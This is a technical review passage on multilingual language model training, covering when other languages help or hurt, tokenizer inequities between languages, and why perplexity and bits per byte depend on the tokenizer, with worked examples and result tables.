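Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) ran the most systematic test of when other languages help in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, training more than 10,000 small generative models covering 252 languages. For each target language, they trained monolingual models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens, where enough text was available. They then repeated the training with 10 million to 1 billion tokens added from ten other languages, either the most similar to the target or the least similar.

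Each target language kept its own tokenizer throughout, so changes in score could not come from changes in tokenization. The score was likelihood on unseen text, which is hard to interpret across languages. Chang and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the monolingual results in each language and used it to convert scores into equivalent amounts of monolingual training text. If a multilingual model trained on 1 million tokens of Welsh did as well as a monolingual one would with 1.2 million, then the other languages helped as much as 20% more Welsh text would have.

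For languages with 1 million tokens, adding other languages to the training data was worth up to 33% more text in the target language on average when the added languages were similar to it, and 22% when they were not. Similar grammar seemed to matter more than shared vocabulary. A 33% gain is only 330,000 tokens at this size, and Chang and colleagues remark that collecting more text may often be more practical.

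For languages with 1 billion tokens, adding text in other languages hurt performance instead of helping. Adding 1 billion tokens of other languages did as much harm as removing 63% of the target language's text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest. Similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones, the opposite of the pattern for languages with little training data.

The largest of these models had 45 million parameters, less than half as many as BERT. The losses shrank as models grew, so these figures probably overstate the harm in modern models.

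### ATLAS: a formula for the trade-off

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, took the question to larger models, with 774 training runs of 10 million to 8 billion parameters on web text in more than 400 languages. They looked for a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training text. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. They used a version designed not to depend on the vocabulary.) The standard law for English is

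loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to results. A bigger model shrinks the middle term and more text shrinks the last one.

In a multilingual model it isn't obvious what to count as D. Longpre and colleagues replaced it with "effective data", a weighted sum:

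D_eff = S(target language) + τ₁ S(partner 1) + τ₂ S(partner 2) + τ₃ S(partner 3) + τ_other S(all other languages)

The partners are the three languages that appear most often alongside the target in the training mixtures. Each τ is a fitted weight. With a weight of 0.1, for example, ten tokens of a partner would count as one token of the target.

S discounts repetition, which is unavoidable for languages with little text. Up to the number of distinct tokens available, U, every token counts in full. After that,

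S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ sets how quickly repetition stops helping. If λ were 1, a second pass through the text would be worth 63% of the first, and endless passes would be worth only one more in total.

The amount of Finnish in a multilingual model's training data is only a moderate guide to how well the model predicts Finnish. When Longpre and colleagues tested the law on multilingual runs held back from the fitting, a version that counted only target-language text explained 70% of the variation in loss, and adding the other languages raised this to 98%. For language mixtures not used in the fitting, the law explained 66% of the variation with all other languages lumped together and 82% with separate weights for the partner languages.

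#### Measuring how one language affects another

To measure how much a source language helps a target language, Longpre and colleagues trained a monolingual model of 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of the target and recorded its loss. They then trained a bilingual model on equal parts of both languages and counted the total tokens it needed to reach the same loss. The bilingual transfer score is

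score = 2 − (tokens for the bilingual model / tokens for the monolingual model)

Suppose the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens. Half of them are in the target language, so it has used as much target text as the monolingual model, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is +0.5, because training on the source language reduced the amount of target text it needed. If it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5, because training on the source language increased that amount.

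The researchers scored how much training on one language helps or hurts another, measuring this directly for pairs drawn from about ten languages. For the rest of a 38-by-38 grid, they estimated scores from experiments that needed less compute, in which they trained a multilingual model further on one language and tracked its loss in the others. The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that do not, so even languages with a common script typically interfered with each other a little. Related pairs such as Spanish and Portuguese did help each other. English was among the five most useful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main grid. Help was not reliably mutual, as a pair's scores in the two directions were almost uncorrelated (−0.11). Larger models showed less interference.

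#### What multilinguality costs

Longpre and colleagues trained models on one language with its own vocabulary, on one language with a multilingual vocabulary, and on a mixture of 420 languages with a multilingual vocabulary. They report that a multilingual vocabulary and a multilingual mixture each raise the computation needed to reach a given loss, most of all for English. The effect of the vocabulary varies a lot by language. Their fitted formulas give a loss of about 0.86 for a model of 2 billion parameters trained on 100 billion English tokens with an English vocabulary, and 0.91 with the multilingual one. For French and Russian, the two vocabularies give roughly equal losses.

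To measure the curse, they trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages in equal shares and added the number of languages, K, to the law:

loss = E + A K^φ / N^α + B K^ψ / D^β

Here D is the text per language and K is the number of languages. The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Going from one language to 50 makes the model-size term 54% larger through K^φ, which is the curse. It also makes the text term 14% smaller through K^ψ, because training on one language improves performance on others. Since the penalty is in the model-size term, it shrinks as the model grows, and adding parameters reduces it more than adding text does.

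By this formula, a developer who wants to serve four times as many languages without losing quality in any of them needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens, or 32% less text per language. Computation, which grows with parameters times tokens, rises to about 3.8 times the original. Training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times the original computation, so combining them saves only about 4%. A better reason to train one big model is that it needs less text in each language, which matters a great deal for Basque and very little for English.

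#### When starting from scratch wins

A developer who wants a model for one language can also take a finished multilingual model and train it further on that language. Longpre and colleagues compared this with training from scratch in eight languages, using 2-billion-parameter models and the same number of new tokens for both. The multilingual start was better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. They do not explain why. The computation needed to reach the crossover grows roughly as N^1.65, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters about triples it. The crossover point also depends on the starting model, and would move if that model had a different mixture of training data or less training.

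Few languages have that much text. In HPLT 3.0, French has 584 billion tokens and Spanish has 658 billion, both above the top of the range. Czech has 126 billion, just below the bottom, and Finnish has about half of what it would need. This comparison is rough because the tokenizers differ and the law behind the crossover doesn't account for repeated data. Still, it suggests that for a model of this size, starting from a multilingual model is better than training from scratch for all but a few large languages.

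### The winner changes with the budget

Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, reproduced the whole reversal within one language. They limited Arabic to 200 million tokens and trained about 1,000 models, some on Arabic alone, repeated up to 100 times, and others on Arabic mixed with fresh English. At 150 million parameters, English did not help. At 1.43 billion parameters, the best mixture by Arabic loss was 90% English, and adding the English helped as much as having 3.2 times as much Arabic.

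English text helped far more by another measure. On a science quiz for schoolchildren, machine-translated into Arabic, the largest bilingual model did as well as a monolingual one would have done with 8.1 times as much Arabic. Jeha and colleagues suggest that the English text supplied facts missing from the 200 million tokens of Arabic, and that the quiz tests such knowledge while likelihood on Arabic text mostly does not measure it. The two measures could rank models in opposite orders. A monolingual model with 500 million tokens of Arabic had a lower loss than the bilingual models with 200 million, but on the quiz the bilingual models beat monolingual ones trained on far more Arabic text.

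The gains are much larger than the 33% that Chang and colleagues found, most likely because the models are up to 30 times bigger and have the capacity for the extra English. The comparison favors the bilingual models in one respect, because the largest of them could train on 97 billion tokens and the monolingual ones on only 20 billion. This was deliberate, since the experiment was designed for a setting where Arabic text is scarce and computation is plentiful. More computation would not have helped the largest monolingual model much, because with the standard settings it reached its lowest loss after only seven passes through the Arabic text.

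### What to hold equal

Researchers have to decide which quantity to hold equal, and each choice answers a different question.

| Held equal | What still differs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the target language | The multilingual model gets more training in total | Do other languages help or harm this one? |
| Total computation | The multilingual model gets less of the target language | Which model should a developer with a fixed budget train? |
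| Number of parameters | The multilingual model has to share them | Which model is better at the same running cost? |
| Content per language, scaled by byte premium | Cleanliness and subject matter | Does a given design suit one language better than another? |

Chang and colleagues held the first and third equal, as did the experiment with pixel models. A developer working on Basque who has already collected all available Basque text should look at comparisons of this kind, because that text will be the same whichever model they build.

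Holding total computation equal suits a developer with a fixed number of graphics processors and plenty of text. The developer must still decide how to divide that computation between languages. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) describes models trained on 100 million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese. Giving one language a moderately larger share improved results in all three compared with an even split, though a very large imbalance helped less.

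Whether models are matched on English data or on total training data can change a measured difference more than threefold. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, trained 40 models of 310 million parameters, some on English alone and some on English plus one of eight other languages. They measured how differently two models represent English concepts, for example where "wedding dress" falls on a scale from red to white, and subtracted the difference that chance produces between two English-only models. The typical remaining difference was 0.16 when both models had the same amount of English. It was 0.53 when both had the same total training, which left the bilingual model with half as much English. The larger figure includes the effect of missing English, so the smaller one is closer to the effect of the second language itself.

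## Do tokenizers treat languages unequally?

A model can perform differently on two languages with the same amount of training text, because its tokenizer may split one into many more tokens than the other. Most current models use tokenizers built with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens. As a result, the language with the most text gets most of the vocabulary.

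### Byte-pair encoding on 23 words

If a sample contains *the* ten times, *this* six times, *is* twice and the Finnish word *talo* (house) five times, BPE starts with the eight distinct letters. A twelve-entry vocabulary leaves room for four merges, and BPE recounts the adjacent pairs within words before each one.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 16 | th |
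| 2 | th + e | 10 | the |
| 3 | i + s | 8 | is |
| 4 | th + is | 6 | this |

The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order. *The*, *this* and *is* are now one token each, and an unseen word such as *thesis* becomes *the + s + is*. *Talo* stays in four pieces because each of its pairs occurs five times and some English pair was always more frequent. None of the new entries come from Finnish, although more than a fifth of the words in the training text are Finnish.

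A real vocabulary often has room for 100,000 merges or more, but dozens of languages must share them. A minor variant of a common English word can be more frequent than an everyday word in a small language. In *MoTo*, Altıntaş and Raffel (2026) found six entries for variants of *hello* in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2.

Most real tokenizers also start from bytes instead of letters. A Thai character takes three bytes, so BPE has to use merges to build single characters before it can join them into words. Before any merging, most tokenizers split text at spaces and punctuation, using rules that suit English. One widely used rule splits off *'d*, which works for *I'd*. Altıntaş and Raffel point out that it also cuts the Turkish *Türkiye'de* (in Turkey) into *Türkiye*, *'d* and *e*, which breaks up the ending *-de*.

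### How large the gaps are, and why

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, counted tokens in translations of the same sentences. Some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. The gaps appeared in all 17 tokenizers tested, including those designed for many languages. Even for models that read single characters or bytes, the differences were more than fourfold.

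One of the worst cases is Shan, a language of Myanmar, which can need 15 times as many tokens as the same text in English with GPT-4's tokenizer. Kim and Jung (2026) calculate in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* that a model that can read 128,000 tokens at once therefore has room for only as much Shan text as would take about 8,500 tokens in English.

Commercial services usually charge by the token, so these gaps also affect prices. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) studied 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more and got poorer results.

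Unbalanced data explains only part of the gap. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) removed competition between languages by building about 7,000 tokenizers, each for one of 97 languages. They used 300 megabytes of text per language and the same vocabulary sizes for all. Token counts for translations of the same sentences still differed widely across languages.

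Spaces were one cause. Most tokenizers never merge across a space, so a sentence needs at least one token for each space-separated word, and languages differ in how many such words they use for the same content. The share of spaces in a text accounted for 16% of the variation between languages. When Arnett and colleagues allowed merges across spaces, token counts fell and became more even across languages at every vocabulary size they tried.

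Larger vocabularies lowered the counts but left the spread between languages about as wide, whereas choosing a different vocabulary size for each language narrowed it a great deal. Training tokenizers on translated text, to match the subject matter of the test sentences, changed the counts by only about 1%. The three best predictors together accounted for only 30% of the variation.

### How token counts affect a test

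Altıntaş and Raffel found that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.2 uses, on average, 2.26 times as many tokens for a Greek sentence as for its English translation. On a service that charges by the token, the input for a Greek test would therefore cost about 2.26 times as much as the input for the same test in English.

The Greek model may also get fewer solved examples, which researchers often put in the prompt before the question. If the model can read 4,096 tokens and an English example takes 200, then 20 examples fit. A Greek example would take about 450 tokens, so only nine would fit. Researchers can avoid this difference by using five examples in both languages, though the longest Greek questions might still not fit.

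Long documents cause a similar problem for encoders. BERT models take at most 512 tokens at a time, and a simple test program discards the rest. At the rates Virtanen and colleagues measured on Finnish Wikipedia, 512 tokens hold about 360 words and punctuation marks with FinBERT's tokenizer and about 260 with mBERT's. If the evidence for a document's topic appears only around the 300th word, it would be included in FinBERT's input but cut from mBERT's.

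Multiple-choice tests are affected through the way the program picks the model's answer. It often computes the probability of each answer's full text and takes the highest. The logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens, and every token makes it more negative, so an answer in many pieces tends to score worse. Some programs therefore divide by the number of tokens. That can reverse the result, as in this invented case:

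| Answer | Tokens | Total log-probability | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −6 | −3.0 |
| B | 5 | −7 | −1.4 |

Ranking the answers by total score selects A, and ranking them by average score per token selects B, although the model's probabilities are the same in both cases. B may have the higher average only because the tokenizer split a rare name into five pieces and the later pieces were easy to predict from the earlier ones. Dividing by the number of characters, another common choice, at least uses a length that does not depend on the tokenizer.

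Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, measured how much the tokenizer alone can change such scores. They used untrained models that give every token the same probability, with 81 English vocabularies from 256 entries to about a million. Accuracy shifted by up to a few points when the program scored the text of the answers, but did not change when the model only had to pick a letter such as A or B. A trained model might be less sensitive, but a few points is more than the gap between many of the models in published comparisons.

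Tasks that label single words, such as finding names in a text, have a different problem. Human annotators give each word one label, but an encoder produces one output per token. mBERT cuts *valtiovarainministeri* into six tokens, so it has six outputs for one label. The usual fix is to train and score only the output for the first token, here *valt*. This may do little harm, because the encoder uses the whole word to compute that output. That would fit the experiment by Rust and colleagues, in which the tokenizer made little consistent difference to finding names.

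### Do more even token counts raise task scores?

#### Giving the worst-off language the next merge

Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed how BPE chooses its merges. Before each merge, their method counts tokens on a small set of translated sentences to find the language that currently needs the most tokens, then merges the most frequent pair in that language. On the 23-word sample, if the measure is tokens per word, the four merges would alternate between Finnish and English. *Talo* would end up as two tokens and *the* as one, while *this* would still take three.

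The Gini coefficient can measure how unequally a tokenizer treats languages. It is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens and rises towards 1 as the counts become more unequal. For 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000, it fell from 0.064 with ordinary BPE to 0.007.

To test how the method affects task performance, Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters and tested them in 22 languages on up to 12 benchmarks. They used hybrid versions, which make the first half of the merges in the ordinary way and even out the counts somewhat less than the full method. With the simpler hybrid, scores rose in 14 languages, fell in 6 and stayed the same in 2. The average gain was about 0.2 points, and nearly all the changes were within the margin of error. The largest change was a drop of 3.7 points in Persian, where the standard error was over 5.

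The experiment was designed to check for general harm, and it showed none. The models were so weak that a modest benefit was unlikely to show up. In Bengali, the model with ordinary BPE scored 24.95%, about the 25% expected from guessing.

Evening out the counts also had a downside for English. The next table shows Altıntaş and Raffel's counts of tokens per sentence, scaled so that Llama's count for English is 1. "Joint BPE" is ordinary BPE trained on all the languages together, and MoTo is their method.

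| Language | Llama 3.2 | Joint BPE | Parity-Aware BPE | MoTo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.31 | 1.22 |
| Chinese | 1.29 | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| Vietnamese | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 1.34 |
| Hungarian | 2.13 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| Greek | 2.26 | 1.48 | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Average of 20 languages | 1.60 | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.35 |

All four vocabularies have roughly 120,000 to 128,000 entries. Parity-Aware BPE comes closest to equal token counts across languages, but joint BPE needs fewer tokens on average. Most of the improvement over Llama comes from training the tokenizer on a better mix of languages.

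#### A separate tokenizer for each language

MoTo, short for Mixture of Tokenizers, gives each of 21 languages its own BPE tokenizer with 8,000 entries and its own rules for splitting text. The French rules, for example, let *l'école* (the school) become a single token. Altıntaş and Raffel combined the vocabularies, storing each shared entry once, which left 119,716 entries. A language label on each document determines which tokenizer splits it.

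They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on roughly 105 billion tokens, 40% of them English, and changed only the tokenizer. MoTo did better than Llama's tokenizer in 18 of the 21 languages, with the largest gains in languages such as Farsi, Chinese, Japanese, Turkish and Vietnamese. English performance did not drop, although English had only 8,000 vocabulary entries. Its average score over seven benchmarks was 0.5 points higher, with a standard error of 0.4.

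The gains in task scores are real, but it is unclear whether more even token counts caused them. Joint BPE also beat Llama's tokenizer in most languages, and its token counts were about as even as MoTo's, with a Gini coefficient of 0.047 against 0.045. Extra training text could explain some of the improvement, as Altıntaş and Raffel suggest. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, but by the counts in the table, a given number of tokens covers about 54% more Hungarian text with MoTo than with Llama's tokenizer.

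How the tokenizer splits the text seems to matter too. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points on average, and by 12.9 in Farsi, when each training document was assigned to a random tokenizer from the set. A random tokenizer usually produces more tokens and stranger ones, so this experiment cannot separate the two effects. It also included only one trained model for each setting, so it doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs.

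#### Fewer bytes for some scripts

Kim and Jung changed the bytes that BPE starts from. UTF-8 uses three bytes for a Thai or Chinese character and one for an English letter, while UTF-16 uses two for either. Their method, Universal Byte-Level Encoding, keeps UTF-8 for characters that need only one or two bytes and switches to UTF-16 for the rest, so Thai and Chinese characters start at two bytes and English letters stay at one.

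The change helps most where BPE has learned few merges for a script. With a vocabulary of 32,000 trained on 101 languages, the average for Santali, a language of India, fell from 341 tokens per sentence to 223. The English count stayed at 31, so Santali went from using eleven times as many tokens as English to seven times as many. Token counts fell in 189 of 204 languages. The Gini coefficient fell by 9%, but by only 2% with a vocabulary of 256,000, which has room for more merges in every script.

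More text fits into the same space, and Kim and Jung found that models processed prompts faster, by 45% in Amharic with a tokenizer trained on six languages. With the 101-language tokenizers, their models scored 34.4% on XNLI, against 34.3% with ordinary BPE, and 23.7% on Belebele, against 24.8%. Guessing gives 33% and 25%. The evidence so far is that the method reduces computation, but models this small, at 182 million parameters, cannot show whether it helps or hurts on these tasks.

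Kim and Jung's results also show why the Gini coefficient can mislead. Using UTF-16 for every character gave the most even token counts among the byte encodings they compared with BPE, but partly by raising English from 31 tokens per sentence to 41.

### Do fewer tokens mean a better model?

Developers often treat a low token count as a sign of a good tokenizer. This is plausible because each token then carries more content and a model can take in more text at once. Arnett and colleagues review several studies that found better task scores with fewer tokens, and one careful experiment in English that found no relationship. They suspect that English is a poor test case because its tokenizers already produce some of the lowest counts, and that reducing the count could matter more in languages where it is high. They did not train any language models, so they could not test this. They also suggest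 that a tokenizer could produce too few tokens, because a model does a fixed amount of computation per token and would do less for each sentence.

The English results from MoTo suggest that using more tokens does not always lower accuracy. English needed 22% more tokens with MoTo than with Llama's tokenizer, and 31% more with Parity-Aware BPE, yet average accuracy was slightly higher with both. The accuracy differences are about the size of the standard error, so the safest reading is that the extra tokens did no visible harm.

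Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, studied the question on a larger scale, with 123 models and 54 tokenizers. In the main comparison, they kept the model design, training text and number of training tokens the same. Tokenizer choice affected every language, most of all those with the least training text.

In one study, the tokenizer properties that correlated with better models differed between languages. Nine measures, fitted separately for each language, predicted which of two tokenizers would give the better model 89% of the time. Token counts and similar measures are therefore informative, but a rule that works for German may fail for Thai. The study judged model quality by likelihood on unseen text, a measure that has tokenizer biases of its own.

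*TokEval* (2026), a toolkit that calculates the Gini coefficient and fertility for 31 languages, warns that its fairness measures reflect how many tokens text in each language needs, not directly how well a model handles the language.

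## Can models with different tokenizers be scored on the same text?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a Finnish-only generative model or a multilingual one is better at Finnish. The developer can check which model gives a higher probability to unseen Finnish text. But the models have different tokenizers that split the text differently, and this affects most ways of turning their predictions into a score.

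### From probabilities to scores

A token's cost in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, based on the tokens before it. A token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits. The sum over the whole text is the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

NLL = −[log₂ p(token 1) + log₂ p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log₂ p(last token | all earlier tokens)]

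The other common scores divide this total by a length:

- perplexity = 2^(NLL / number of tokens)
- bits per character = NLL / number of characters
- bits per byte = NLL / number of bytes

Lower is better for all of them. A perplexity of 64 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity can't be compared between models with different tokenizers, because it is averaged per token and the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. FinBERT's tokenizer splits *valtiovarainministeri* into two tokens, and mBERT's splits it into six. Suppose two generative models use these tokenizers and both give the word a probability of 1 in 4,096, a loss of 12 bits. The model with two tokens averages 6 bits per token, a perplexity of 64, and the model with six tokens averages 2 bits, a perplexity of 4. The second model gets the better score even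 though its tokenizer is worse for Finnish and both predicted the word equally well. Bits per byte gives both models 12/21, or 0.57, because the word has 21 bytes whatever the tokenizer.

*Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) used this principle to convert between scores: the amount of information in a test text is the same however one divides it up. Anyone who knows the token count can therefore convert a published perplexity:

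bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × log₂(perplexity)

On a single text, bits per character and bits per byte differ only by a constant factor, so they rank models identically. Bytes became the usual choice partly because it is not always clear what counts as one character. An *é*, for example, can be one symbol or an *e* followed by an accent. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) credits the developers of the Pile, a large English training dataset, with popularising bits per byte in 2020. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that measures how well models predict many kinds of text, uses bits per byte when vocabularies have to differ. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) gives the usual justification, that the byte count depends only on the raw text, not the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) still uses the measure to compare tokenizations fairly. These comparisons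 apply only to one text in one language, because translations differ in their byte counts.

Even in one language, the tokenizer can affect bits per byte because of how the score is computed. Test programs commonly cut a long document into chunks that fit the model and score each chunk separately. The first tokens of a chunk are hard to predict because the model sees little or no text before them. A tokenizer that splits Finnish into many tokens cuts the same document into more chunks, so its model has to make more of these hard predictions. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* explains that overlapping the chunks reduces the problem but takes more computation.

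The usual calculation also counts only one way of splitting the text, although a model could instead produce *the* as *t + h + e*. The tokenizer's own split usually has almost all of the probability. According to the literature that Schaeffer and Koyejo review, the exceptions include long, complex words, which are common in Finnish.

### Two models that have learned nothing

In this invented example, two models read the same 1,000-byte text before any training. Each gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability.

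| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 32,768 | 262,144 |
| Bits per token | 15 | 18 |
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
| NLL in bits | 3,750 | 3,600 |
| Perplexity | 32,768 | 262,144 |
| Bits per byte | 3.75 | 3.60 |

A has the better perplexity and B has the better bits per byte, though neither has learned anything. With a larger vocabulary, each guess takes more bits but the text needs fewer guesses, and the two effects rarely cancel exactly. Here B has better bits per byte than A if it needs 208 tokens or fewer, and worse if it needs 209 or more.

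Schaeffer and Koyejo ran this test on real text. For each language, they trained a byte-pair encoding (BPE) tokenizer on 10 gigabytes of web text, up to about a million entries (262,144 for Hindi). BPE adds entries one at a time, so each smaller vocabulary is the beginning of the full list. They could therefore count the tokens in a separate text exactly, at every vocabulary size, and calculate the score of a model that guesses uniformly. An untrained model guesses almost uniformly under common modern ways of setting its initial parameters.

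| Language | Vocabulary with the lowest score | Bits per byte there | Bits per byte at the largest vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24,114 | 3.24 | 3.93 |
| French | 26,977 | 3.32 | 3.97 |
| Hindi | 504 | 2.58 | 4.52 |
| Russian | 117,360 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Chinese | none found up to about a million | – | 3.21 |

Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, even for an untrained model. If the tokenizer cuts text into blocks of a fixed number of bytes, an untrained model scores 8 bits per byte, whatever the block size. With BPE, it scores much lower because BPE builds its vocabulary from real text, and guessing at random from common words and word parts produces plausible text more often than guessing random bytes. A BPE vocabulary therefore contains information about the language before the model is trained.

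Scores depend on how the vocabulary was built as well as on its size. SuperBPE is a variant of BPE that can merge across spaces, so one token can cover several words. The scores of untrained models using released BPE and SuperBPE tokenizers, each with 200,000 entries, differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text.

Before training, a model with a multilingual vocabulary probably has a higher loss per word in a language such as Finnish than a model with a Finnish vocabulary. FinBERT's tokenizer has 50,000 entries and needs 1.43 tokens per word or punctuation mark, so uniform guessing would give a loss of about 22 bits per word. mBERT's tokenizer has 119,547 entries and needs 1.97 tokens, which would give about 33 bits. Training should shrink this gap, since a model soon learns that Thai tokens hardly ever occur in Finnish text, but an experiment on untrained models cannot show how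 much of the gap remains.

### Does a lower score mean better answers?

Schaeffer and Koyejo also tested the trained models released with *TokEval*. These share a 24-layer design and were trained on the same documents in the same order, but they use 85 different tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared them on four English benchmarks: BLiMP (grammar), GSM8K (school mathematics), and MBPP and HumanEval (programming). They measured bits per byte on each benchmark's problems and reference answers, or on the grammatical sentences for BLiMP. If fewer bits meant better answers, bits per byte would have a strong negative correlation with task scores.

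| Benchmark | Correlation with the task score | Strongest correlation that noise would allow |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | +0.02 | 0.90 |
| MBPP | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | −0.28 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | −0.30 | 0.66 |

The limits in the last column come from models that were trained twice, which show how much scores vary by chance. This variation weakens the correlations, but not enough to explain how weak they are.

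Other work on tokenizers has found the same mismatch between bits per byte and task performance. In *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026), models that read bytes instead of tokens had lower bits per byte than a token-based model but did worse on tasks. In *TokEval*, the tokenizer properties that tracked task accuracy, such as the handling of digits and line breaks, were different from those that predicted bits per byte.

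Tomasz Limisiewicz, a co-author of *Breaking the Token Ceiling*, replied on X that researchers should measure bits per byte on unseen text from the pretraining mixture, where he considers it "a good early signal". Schaeffer and Koyejo also tested this. They found a rank correlation of −0.65 with GSM8K scores, which supports him, but only −0.26 with HumanEval, −0.16 with MBPP and +0.11 with BLiMP. They object that a score on one kind of text does not measure ability on another. That is a fair point, but a correlation of −0.65 could still help a developer who only wants to pick promising models early.

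These 85 models also differ in little besides their tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite earlier work in which bits per character did track benchmark scores across released models that also differed in size and training text. A large gap in bits per byte between a weak model and a strong one can therefore still help predict which will do better on tasks, but a small gap between two similar models with different tokenizers is of little help.

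#### Where the bits go

Schaeffer and Koyejo explain the mismatch by splitting the cost of a correct answer into three parts. For a multiple-choice question, these are:

- format: −log₂ P(the response is one of the options)
- decision: −log₂ P(the response is the correct option, given that it is one of the options)
- rendering: −log₂ P(the response has this exact wording, given that it is the correct option)

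The format, decision and rendering parts add up to the total loss. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 4/128 to the correct answer and 2/128, 1/128 and 1/128 to the three wrong ones. The four options together have a probability of 1/16, so the format accounts for 4 bits. The correct answer has half of that probability, so the decision accounts for 1 bit. Each option has only one wording here, so rendering adds nothing and the total is 5 bits.

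If a model with another tokenizer makes all four probabilities four times as large, the loss from the format falls to 2 bits and the total loss to 3. This lowers bits per byte by 40%. The decision still contributes 1 bit and the model picks the same answer, so accuracy does not change.

When a task has many correct answers, the score depends on how the reference answer is written. Many programs can pass the same tests, for example, but bits per byte on one reference program penalizes a model for any probability it gave to the others.

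To see which part differs in practice, Schaeffer and Koyejo scored 49 trained models from two collections on four multiple-choice benchmarks, using either the answer's letter or its full text, for 16 conditions in all. In every condition, the decision accounted for less than half of the change in bits per byte across tokenizers. When they scored the full text, the decision's share ranged from 3% to 46%. The rest came from the format, which has no effect on accuracy.

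The decision term tracked accuracy more closely than the total did. Across 24 tokenizers, its rank correlation with accuracy on ARC-Easy, a school science quiz, was −0.89, against −0.37 for the total over the whole answer. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, the figures were −0.94 and −0.81, so the total also tracked accuracy well there. All of these models are small, with roughly a billion parameters, and they scored at chance when they had to answer with a letter. The shares could be different for stronger models.

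### Can a better formula remove the tokenizer?

One alternative to bits per byte is the unigram-normalised loss. It compares each prediction with that of a unigram model, which knows how often each token occurs but ignores the context:

unigram-normalised loss = average over tokens of −log₂ [p(token | earlier tokens) / frequency of the token]

Its supporters call it insensitive to vocabulary size. Their main evidence is its correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, across models of 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters with various vocabularies. Schaeffer and Koyejo recovered the 56 data points from the published chart and found that model size explains the correlation, because bigger models do better on both scores. When they subtracted the average for each model size, leaving only the differences between vocabularies, the correlation fell to 0.057.

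The two scores also point to different vocabularies. Bits per character was lowest at the largest vocabulary tried, 96,256 entries, for every model size. The unigram-normalised loss was lowest between 10,240 and 48,128. Rearranging the formula shows why they can disagree:

unigram-normalised loss = (bytes / tokens) × (bits per byte of the model − bits per byte of the unigram model)

The token count is back in the formula, along with the dependence on the tokenizer that bits per byte was supposed to avoid.

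#### The tokenizer trilemma

Schaeffer and Koyejo then proved that the search for a fully neutral score is hopeless. They list three properties that one would want:

- **Only the truth scores best.** For a given tokenizer, a model that gives every text its true probability has a better expected score than a model that makes any other predictions.
- **Same predictions, same score.** If two models agree on the probability of every text, their scores are equal, even when their tokenizers cut the text up differently.
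- **Untrained models tie.** Models that have learned nothing get the same score under every tokenizer.

No score can have all three properties when the untrained models make different predictions, as they generally do with BPE. The untrained models A and B from the example above illustrate the proof. Suppose someone produces texts by drawing tokens at random from A's vocabulary, so A's predictions are exactly right. Let C be a model that uses A's tokenizer but gives every text the same probability that B gives it. A beats C because only exactly right predictions get the best score. C and B get the same score because they make the same predictions. So A beats B, and the untrained models do not tie.

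The proof assumes that C can exist. This is true in principle, because a tokenizer that loses no information can express any set of predictions, but a network of a fixed size might not be able to copy B exactly.

| Score | Only the truth scores best | Same predictions, same score | Untrained models tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL per token | yes | no | no |
| Bits per byte | yes | yes | no |
| Bits per byte minus the untrained model's score | yes | no | yes |
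| Unigram-normalised loss | yes | no | yes, if the unigram model counts as untrained |

Which score to use depends on whether you want to know how compactly a model encodes the text or how much it improved during training. Suppose training brings model A from 3.75 to 1.00 bits per byte and model B from 3.60 to 0.90. B encodes the text in fewer bits, but A improved more, by 2.75 bits per byte against 2.70.

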